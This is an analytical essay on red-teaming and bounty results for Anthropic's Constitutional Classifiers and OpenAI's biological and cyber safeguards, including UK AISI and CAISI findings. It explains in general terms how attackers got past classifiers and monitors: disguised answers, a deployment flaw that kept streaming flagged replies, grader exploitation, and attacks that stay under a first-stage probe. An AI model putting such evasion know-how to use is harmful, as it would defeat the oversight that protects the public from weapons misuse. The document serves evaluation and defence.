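*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers, each a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned for classification. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt. After each token of the reply, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply at that point. Because the output classifier receives only the reply, the team trained the input classifier to block prompts that ask for a disguised answer.

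The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. The chemical weapons version allows explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic gave the rules to a helpful-only model, one trained to help but not to refuse, and had it write example requests and replies of both allowed and prohibited kinds. It then made more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and used another automated process to invent new attacks. It also used harmless text from contractors to train the classifiers on what not to block. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data.

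### A fixed set of attacks

For the automated evaluation, Sharma and colleagues used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the attacks targeted ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the paper, reports 10,000 generated prompts. The team set aside 5,681 that used techniques missing from the training data. They also dropped any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so the results don't credit the classifiers with blocking attacks that would have failed anyway.

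Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of the prompts with only its refusal training, and to 4.4% with the classifiers. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 4.4% rate is for fixed attacks, although the team designed some of them to get around classifiers. The team also set the classifiers' thresholds partly by how many attacks in its jailbreak dataset they caught, which may make the 4.4% slightly too low. The grading has the opposite effect because it set a low bar for harm. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, and at least two of them.

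### The private bounty

Anthropic opened applications for an invitation-only bounty in the summer of 2024 through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms. Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active testers, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic reports this as more than 3,000 hours. The team based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 testers reported, and acknowledges that people may overstate their hours.

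The testers had to find one jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as a helpful-only model's answers on a rubric, a checklist of the facts a useful answer would contain. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions were answered. It told the testers how the system was built and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after hearing which answers had passed.

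Testers sent in 113 reports, and the team analysed 85 after removing invalid and superseded ones. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six when the team required half the detail a helpful-only model gives, but none answered more than five when it required the same level of detail as that model. Combining all of a tester's reports raised the best result only to six. The programme paid out $95,000.

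One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. The attack had benefited from a flaw in the deployment, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have found this flaw, because the classifier had correctly flagged the reply.

The result applies only to a prototype that was far too strict for commercial use. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because the team put robustness ahead of everything else.

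Even so, participants often got answers to individual questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at half detail, and four answered the hardest. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote on his weblog that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. The paper's definition of a universal jailbreak gives his criticism some support. It requires a jailbreak to work on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain, but the bounty required answers to all ten questions, so a jailbreak that answered nine would have met the definition and still failed the test.

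Sharma and colleagues reply that many of the high-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than getting past the safeguards. Testers earned points with very long answers or with answers to a tamer version of the question, and when the team reviewed this material manually, they found much of it less useful than the scores suggested. The count of partial successes is therefore too high, by an amount they do not estimate.

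They also offer a model, which they call illustrative, of how much partial access would help someone who has to complete many steps in sequence. Based on their most successful tester, they give the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. They find that over many steps the safeguards could cut the chance of success by orders of magnitude. But the model treats the steps as independent, an assumption that fails here much as it does for layers. If an attacker needs a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting them all is 0.6% if the steps are independent. If the same jailbreak tends to work on every step or on none, the chance could approach 60%.

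The bounty also supplied prompts for a layer-by-layer comparison. On a random tenth of the testers' queries, a helpful-only model gave harmful answers about 16% of the time and ordinary Claude about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. Each figure includes the effect of the earlier layers, so the comparison doesn't assume that layers fail independently. The output classifier stopped three quarters of the harmful answers that the earlier layers had let through.

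This is a better way to estimate a stack's performance than multiplying separate miss rates, but it still replays old prompts. The testers had written them to beat both classifiers at once, and had reworded the questions so heavily that most of the prompts got nothing harmful even from a model with no safeguards. The experiment also has no figure for the output classifier alone, so it can't show whether either classifier would have been enough by itself.

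### The public challenge

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online and invited the public to attack it for a week. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer contained enough detail to pass. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

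Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its results chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out those who tried and failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged one winner's jailbreak universal. It judged another's borderline because the winner had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and rework the attack for some others. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, more than it had promised.

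The grader made mistakes. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. It regraded the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

### Why the results differ

| | Automated evaluation | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
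| System | Updated classifiers, October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Strict prototype, June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical weapons classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Attackers | Prepared prompts | 183 vetted testers over two months | 339 participants over one week |
| Feedback | None | One retry after grading | Immediate, unlimited |
| Success means | One harmful answer | One jailbreak answering all ten questions | All eight questions answered; universal if by one jailbreak |
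| Result | 4.4%, against 86% without classifiers | No universal jailbreak | Four passed, one with a universal jailbreak |

The results of 4.4% and zero differ mostly because the tests defined success differently. The automated evaluation counted each answer as a success, and by that standard the private bounty had dozens of successes and the public challenge at least 339. By the bounty's standard, the automated evaluation would also have had zero successes, since no single technique in the prompt set got answers to all ten questions.

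The difference in results between the private bounty and the public challenge is harder to explain, because both the system and the attackers' conditions changed. The prototype's very high refusal rate must have made the private testers' work harder, but they also had only one retry, while participants in the public challenge could submit an answer, see whether it passed and try again within minutes. Anthropic pointed out that real attackers have no such grader and could check instructions for a weapon only by trying them. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those users found.

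No experiment separated these factors. To do that, Anthropic would have had to give both groups the same system, with or without the same rules.

### What a bounty with no winner proves

If every tester independently has the same chance p of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that all n testers fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n for large n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

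If 150 testers all fail, the bound is 2%. For the 183 active testers in the private bounty it is 1.6%, so the bounty supports the claim that fewer than about one in sixty such testers would find a universal jailbreak under those conditions. If the true rate were at that limit, about 16 in every thousand testers would find one, and a single jailbreak might be enough because its finder could share it.

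By the same reasoning, no success in 3,000 hours implies a rate below one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, and one among 339 people, or 0.3%. Both rates fall within the limits from the private bounty, so the two outcomes are consistent with the two systems being equally strong. One success among 339 people gives an upper bound of about 1.4%, slightly tighter than the bound from no successes among 183, so the number of people who made a serious attempt is more informative than whether anyone won.

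The rule also makes the private bounty look more informative than it was. "Active" could mean as few as 15 queries, so the serious attempts probably came from far fewer than 183 people. The testers were also not independent, because they had read about many of the same techniques. If a common approach fails, it fails for everyone who tries it, which reduces the effective sample size further.

The result of the public challenge also depended on how long it ran. If it had closed after five days, Anthropic would have reported that no participant beat the system, but four did in the next two days.

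### Who enters a bounty

The 1.6% bound applies to the people who took part. Extending it to attackers would require the testers to be a random sample of attackers, which they plainly were not.

Anthropic chose participants by having Claude 3 Opus, an earlier model, score applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, then inviting the highest scorers. Screening for ethics is sensible when the task is to extract information about weapons, but it excludes the people whose behaviour the test is supposed to predict. Most of those invited had tried to jailbreak models before, and some hunted bugs full time, so as a group they were probably better at jailbreaking than the amateurs the classifiers are mainly meant to stop, but probably worse than a specialist team paid to work on it for a year.

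Payment affects how hard people try and when they stop. In the private bounty, an answer with half the detail earned the same as a complete one, so a tester had no financial reason to improve it. Sharma and colleagues concede that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Someone with a working jailbreak may also think it is worth more than $15,000 or not want to hand it over.

Secrecy deters other researchers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a standing programme that offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological questions. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and without permission they may not describe the safeguards or the test questions, or publish any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. A researcher whose career depends on publishing has good reason to stay out. Anthropic also has good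 reasons for the terms, since a published jailbreak helps attackers, but outsiders must rely on the company's own account of what the testers found.

The lack of bans in testing biases the result in the other direction. The standing programme gives testers free access to a separate copy of the guarded model for authorised attacks, so they can fail thousands of times, whereas an ordinary customer who did so would risk a ban. The programme aims to test whether Anthropic's monitoring notices the attacks, but not how far bans would slow an attacker.

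A bounty's result may therefore understate how well the safeguards hold against an amateur and overstate how well they hold against a well-funded team. The result is still useful to a developer mainly worried about amateurs, but it cannot be converted into a probability that the safeguards will hold against everyone.

### The 2026 classifiers

In 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack an updated version of its classifiers before release (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report what testers found in that generation and in three later designs. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered at half the detail of an unguarded model, so partial success is now measured separately.

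| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

The system in the first row has the same basic design as the prototype, an input classifier and an output classifier, but its thresholds are practical for a company to use. It refused 0.073% of production traffic, compared with the prototype's 44%. At those settings, testers found four jailbreaks that answered every question, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimate. The models behind the classifiers had also changed, so the thresholds may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the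 prototype's clean record in the private bounty shouldn't be treated as evidence about the product.

The successor classifiers evaluate the reply together with the prompt, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. In the production version, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system flags an exchange for refusal. In December 2025, on production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation.

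This arrangement saves money, but the pair's miss rate is no longer the product of the two classifiers' miss rates. In the older design, either classifier could block an exchange, so an attack had to get past both. Here, an attack that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the second classifier, so the miss rates roughly add. If the probe failed to pass on 2% of attacks and the second classifier missed 5% of those it received, the pair would miss 6.9%, while multiplying would give 0.1%. Designers compensate by setting a low threshold for the probe, which is why it passes on a hundred times more traffic than the system refuses.

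Cunningham and colleagues checked whether the two classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers. But the team chose the averaging weights on the same test data, and all the attacks were fixed in advance.

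Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of any system they evaluated, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the production version were no better than the last generation, and testers found vulnerabilities at random at the old rate, they would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none in 198,000 queries, and about a one-in-three chance of finding no jailbreak that answered everything. The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, which is somewhat better evidence of progress.

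The rules also changed between rows. For the two-stage and production versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also showed testers sample questions with their rubrics, and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on many questions. Most of these changes should have helped the testers and so made the newer systems look weaker in the comparison, but the new questions could have been easier or harder than the old ones.

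No bounty tester found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions for the two-stage system, in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote, expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is direct evidence that a bounty can miss jailbreaks that other attackers would find. Cunningham and colleagues describe no comparable expert attack on the production version, so its record of no universal jailbreaks comes from the kind of testing that missed them in the previous version.

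They also found that a successful jailbreak can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly in normal use, but 32% under one attack and 49% under another. They don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and other defences that had survived thousands of hours of human red teaming. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard. The institute's specialists needed months to develop the method, while Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. Both Anthropic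 and OpenAI have since added countermeasures. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone will be enough and recommends that developers also look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

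## OpenAI's biological safeguards: figures for each tier and what government testers found

In 2025 OpenAI published system cards for two of its products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AI companies issue system cards with new models to describe how they tested them. These two give figures for each product's separate safeguards and report what outside testers achieved against the complete systems. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) came out in July with a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, and the GPT-5 card followed in August. The outside testers included two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

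OpenAI treated both products as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and called the decision precautionary.

### The safeguards and their figures

OpenAI trained both models to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning biology that can serve medicine as well as weapons. Two monitors scan users' messages, calls to outside tools and final replies. A fast topic classifier decides whether content concerns biology, and if so passes it to a slower reasoning monitor, a language model that determines where a reply falls in OpenAI's list of biological threats and whether the user may see it. Separately, automated systems and human reviewers look through conversations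 for users to ban.

| Safeguard | Test material | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | 87.9% of replies safe | 92.1% of replies safe |
| Refusal training | Filtered high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of replies safe | 95.7% of replies safe |
| Topic classifier | Content resembling real traffic | Flagged 96.0% of biology content | No new test |
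| Reasoning monitor | Examples chosen for difficulty | Flagged 83.8% of harmful content | No new test |
| Account enforcement | Two days of red-team traffic | Sent every active tester to human review | No figure |

In the refusal tests, a reply counted as safe if the model refused or gave an answer too general to act on. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the same prompts it had used for ChatGPT agent, so some of GPT-5's improvement on the red teamers' prompts may be because nobody had adapted those attacks to it. GPT-5 did slightly worse than ChatGPT agent on the prompts that resemble real traffic.

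The topic classifier's 96% comes from content that resembles ordinary traffic. OpenAI chose a threshold that would catch at least 95% of the biology content in it. Most people who discuss biology with a chatbot don't try to hide the subject, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier catches people who do.

The reasoning monitor was tested on much harder examples, including jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and borderline cases that biology experts had labelled by hand. It missed 16% of the harmful content in this test. It probably misses a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests, but it could miss a larger share in an attack designed against the current version. About 35% of its flags in this test were false alarms, which OpenAI accepted to catch more harmful content.

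OpenAI did not retest the monitors for GPT-5 because it was using the same ones. But a monitor's miss rate depends on the text it classifies, and GPT-5 had new training in "safe completions", which are limited answers in place of flat refusals. Such answers might put more or fewer replies near the monitor's decision boundary, but nobody measured the effect.

OpenAI gives no miss rate for account enforcement. It sent two days of red-team traffic through its review process, which put every active tester in the queue for high-risk cases, and staff then banned the accounts. This is a fair test of how the process handles someone who attacks intensively for two days, but it gives little evidence about a patient attacker who sets off few alarms.

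### How tiers in series combine

If one safeguard catches 95% of harmful content and another catches 85%, the two together catch 99.25%, assuming they fail independently and either can block on its own.

OpenAI's two monitors work in series, like Anthropic's two-stage classifier, so the system blocks content only when both flag it. Here the shares caught multiply:

0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 0.81

The pair catches 81% and misses 19%, about 26 times as much as two safeguards that could each block alone. In terms of the miss rates p₁ and p₂, the pair misses

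p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

The first term is what the topic classifier misses, and the second is what the classifier flags but the reasoning monitor then misses. OpenAI's published figures, 96.0% for the classifier and 83.8% for the monitor, give a combined catch rate of 80%.

The independence assumption matters much less here than it does for safeguards that can each block content alone. A pair of monitors with catch rates of 95% and 85% catches between 80% and 85% of the content, however their misses overlap. The upper figure is what the reasoning monitor would catch if it read everything. Overlapping misses raise the combined catch rate here, whereas they usually lower it. If the topic classifier misses only content that the reasoning monitor would also have missed, it doesn't reduce the combined catch rate.

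OpenAI's description of the two monitors fits this arithmetic, except that the monitors scan several points in an exchange. A topic classifier that misses the question may still flag the answer, so the catch rate for a whole exchange could be higher than 80%. OpenAI has not published that rate.

With refusal training, the model can decline a request regardless of what the monitors do, so harmful content has to get past both. Under the independence assumption, the model's miss rate can be multiplied by the monitors' combined miss rate. For ChatGPT agent this gives 12.1% × 19.6%, or about 2.4%, on the red teamers' prompts and 0.6% on the prompts resembling real traffic. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 are 1.5% and 0.8%. Multiplying all three miss rates, as if the reasoning monitor read everything, would give 0.08% for ChatGPT agent on the red teamers' prompts, about thirty times too low.

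OpenAI's wording encourages that mistake by saying that an attacker would need to bypass the model's refusals "and all layers of system protection". An attacker does have to get past the monitoring as a whole, but the reasoning monitor never checks content that the topic classifier misses.

The 2.4% is only a rough yardstick, and OpenAI did not calculate it. Its three inputs come from different sets of test material, and Karne's results suggest that monitors tend to miss the requests that models answer. If these failures overlapped completely, the residual rate on the red teamers' prompts would be 12.1%.

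### Attacks on the assembled systems

Both cards also report attacks by people from outside the company, in most cases with at least an early version of the monitors running.

| Testers | System | Effort | Result, as OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 red teamers with biosafety-relevant PhDs | ChatGPT agent | Not published | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial bypasses |
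| UK AISI | o3, then ChatGPT agent | Four rounds | Seven universal attacks |
| 19 red teamers with biology PhDs | GPT-5 | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three with practically useful content |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Partial bypasses; one possible full bypass with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan participants | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 jailbreak reports |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model, one past every layer |

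The 16 testers of ChatGPT agent used a pre-release version of the ordinary web product. They tried to score as highly as possible on a checklist of weapons-related content. OpenAI says it either patched each of the 16 worst submissions or decided on review that the content was allowed. It doesn't say how many it patched. Testers submitted only conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 submissions is not an attack success rate.

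FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use, which could make monitoring a single point of failure.

UK AISI got further, with far better access. It started with OpenAI's earlier o3 model and older safeguards, and could read OpenAI's policy and the monitor's chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before a verdict). All seven of its universal attacks (OpenAI's term, for which it gives no threshold) also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them and said it would share the updated system with UK AISI for further testing, so the card contains no independent retest of the released system.

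OpenAI also tested whether the assembled product helped novices. Contractors with science backgrounds outside biology, along with some experienced red teamers, answered written questions about making two biological weapons agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, average scores were 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, they were 36.9% and 37.8%. OpenAI tested whether the benefit exceeded 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Testing instead whether the benefit was smaller than that gives p-values of 0.05 and 0.01, so the study is some evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Each quiz lasted an hour, while OpenAI expects in its threat model that an attacker would need weeks or months with the model.

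For GPT-5, OpenAI's 19 recruits worked through the API, the interface developers use to build on a model, and shared their discoveries in a chat channel. They produced 46 reports, about one every eight hours. OpenAI judged three of them practically useful for weapons development and said its monitor "would have" blocked all three. A prototype of the monitoring was running during the campaign, so OpenAI seems to have reached this verdict by checking finished conversations afterwards. Such a check can't show what the testers would have tried next if the monitor had stopped them.

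The results from Gray Swan, which runs an online arena for attacking AI models, need the same caution. Participants succeeded in 0.98% of attempts. OpenAI sorted the successes into six kinds, reviewed ten of each, and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It found that the other two were grading errors, so the monitor would have blocked every real jailbreak in the sample.

This result looks much better than the monitors' combined catch rate of 80%. If the 58 jailbreaks were independent, monitors with that catch rate would have about three chances in a million of catching them all. But there were only six kinds of jailbreak. If the monitors either catch every example of a kind or miss every one, the sample amounts to six trials, and monitors with an 80% catch rate would catch all six about 27% of the time. The Gray Swan result is therefore compatible with both a nearly perfect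 monitor and the published figures.

UK AISI again found the most serious problem. Several of its jailbreaks overcame GPT-5's refusals without reducing the model's capability, but the monitor flagged the output. One jailbreak got past every safeguard, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card. OpenAI said that developing this jailbreak would in practice have triggered numerous flags and led to a ban.

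### Two governments and a company describe the work

OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes how the British testing was organised. UK AISI began testing in May and continued through both launches, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also disabled account bans and, on request, switched off particular safeguards so that the testers could attack parts of the system separately.

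UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to correct its policy enforcement or retrain its classifiers. OpenAI said the end-to-end testing was especially useful because it exposed configuration mistakes that could let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought that the complete system had become substantially stronger. By the end, universal attacks on it were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags while the attacker was developing them.

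The governments published much less. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the rest. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from the American standards agency NIST, does the same. Neither gives any figures. Almost all public information about the government tests of these two products therefore comes from OpenAI, the company being tested, although UK AISI has endorsed the arrangement and has not disputed OpenAI's account.

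CAISI also had early access to the biological safeguards, but OpenAI published no results from that work. The published findings concern a different danger, an outsider taking over someone else's AI agent. In July, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent and at first thought that nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated its user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The case is a clear example of weaknesses that look harmless when testers examine them one at a time.

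### Where the figures and the attacks disagreed

The published percentages can't be used to rank the safeguards, because they come from different tests. Refusal training scores highest, with 88% to 97% of replies safe, and the reasoning monitor scores lowest, at 84%. The attacks suggest the opposite order. UK AISI, the Gray Swan participants and FAR.AI's testers all repeatedly broke GPT-5's refusals, and the monitor caught nearly everything they produced. The monitor probably scored lower because OpenAI built its test partly out of earlier failures, which made it harder than the model's test.

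The figures also did not reveal the configuration mistakes. A miss rate measures how often a classifier fails to flag harmful content that it receives. If harmful content reaches the user by a route that skips the classifier, the effective miss rate on that route is 100%, whatever the rate in laboratory tests. Testers in Anthropic's private bounty found a similar flaw, in which the system kept sending text that the classifier had already flagged.

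Averages also hide universal jailbreaks. A residual rate of 2.4% could come from a few people with a universal jailbreak who get an answer nearly every time, while everyone else gets none. In that case, the risk depends on how long it takes to find the jailbreak and how soon the developer notices it.

OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a universal jailbreak after release. It judged the risk sufficiently low because finding one would be hard, users who tried might be banned, and its own bounty and response team would deal with jailbreaks that became public. None of these reasons depends on the miss rates of the individual safeguards.

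The outside attacks provide very little information about individual safeguards. UK AISI's seven universal attacks must have got past the monitors, but OpenAI has not published whether the topic classifier missed them or the reasoning monitor checked them and failed to flag them. This matters for improving the system, because a better reasoning monitor can't catch content that the topic classifier doesn't pass to it. The attacks also can't confirm or correct the 96% and 84% figures. Expert attackers deliberately look for failures, and a failure rate can't be calculated from seven failures without the number of attempts.

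The claim that bans would have stopped these attackers also remains untested. UK AISI worked with bans switched off, and OpenAI inferred from the number of flags that a real attacker would have lost the account. The inference is plausible, and the two-day enforcement test supports it, but neither test followed a banned attacker who returned with a new account. OpenAI says it has measures against such returns, but it has published no results for them.

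### How long a jailbreak takes

Miss rates are little help in judging how safeguards hold up against determined attackers, so UK AISI measures the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both, but this took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

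Testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the 7 hours developing a new jailbreak. The time therefore depends partly on what the attackers already know. A developer that blocks every published technique could raise it from minutes to hours without making new techniques any harder to find. Blocking published techniques would still be worth doing, since most people who try to misuse a model can only copy what others have published. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did.

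Two systems are weak evidence of a trend, and UK AISI does not name them. It measured success by how often the model complied with harmful requests, not by whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them. Xander Davies, a UK AISI researcher who presented the same comparison in a talk, called time a "pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones.

The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely by developer and type of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies) describes one model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around 5 hours. UK AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. It found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance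 to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if its monitor is a weaker model that can't follow everything the main model can.

UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so rising times mean only that jailbreaks are harder to find. Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve.

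### GPT-5.5 in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and reported another UK AISI result. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which obtained prohibited content on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, including in longer sessions where the model acts as an agent. These queries concerned cyberattacks, not biology, so the six hours can't be added to the earlier trend as a third point. If anything, the result suggests that OpenAI's cyber safeguards had become much harder to beat than the non-biological safeguards that Davies's team got past in 10 minutes, although the models and the types of harm were different.

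OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final set-up worked. The final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak found by external red teamers hired for separate campaigns, but this tested only attacks OpenAI already knew about.

The cyber safeguards also use a topic classifier that feeds a reasoning monitor, so the arithmetic for tiers in series applies to them too. OpenAI published no catch rates for either monitor, but it did publish refusal training results. On deliberately difficult test cases from real traffic, compliance with its policies fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 92.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had also been trying to reduce unnecessary refusals. Still, the model's failure rate on these cases doubled, leaving more for the monitors to catch.

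The GPT-5.5 card gives less detail on biology than its 2025 predecessors. With sustained effort, expert red teamers could get harmful content out of the model itself. The monitor identified the important jailbreaks, and the final system blocked the jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI gave no rates and no number of testers, hours or attempts, so outsiders can't tell from the card whether the biological safeguards were stronger or weaker than GPT-5's.

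OpenAI opened its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) at the same time, offering $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all of the program's five biological questions from an empty conversation without triggering moderation. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of biological red teamers and considered other applicants. Participants had to keep their prompts, findings and communications confidential.

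The rules make this a strict end-to-end test, because a winning prompt has to beat both the model and the monitors on every question. They also leave out some of the attacks that worry OpenAI. An attacker who works with the model for weeks could use a different jailbreak for each step and build up to a request over a long conversation. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) came a little closer to that situation. It had ten questions and the same $25,000 prize, and offered another $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten using several prompts. The GPT-5.5 terms have no such prize, only smaller awards for partial success at OpenAI's discretion.

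On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward to $50,000, which also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether anyone had won. The original prize was for the first universal jailbreak, so the continued offer suggests that nobody had claimed it by then, but OpenAI may have changed that condition along with the amount. Even if OpenAI confirmed that nobody had won, this would only put an upper limit on how likely such testers are to succeed, and OpenAI has not said how many took part or how long they spent.

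## Claude Fable 5: thousands of hours of testing and a bypass within days

The outside attacks on OpenAI's products led to patches. In June 2026 a bypass of an Anthropic model's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after releasing it.

On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in important software. It released Fable 5 to the general public with several layers of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models shows how much depended on those layers. In a test of writing working attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5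 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8, the latest model in Anthropic's Opus line, in 8.8%.

### The safeguards at launch

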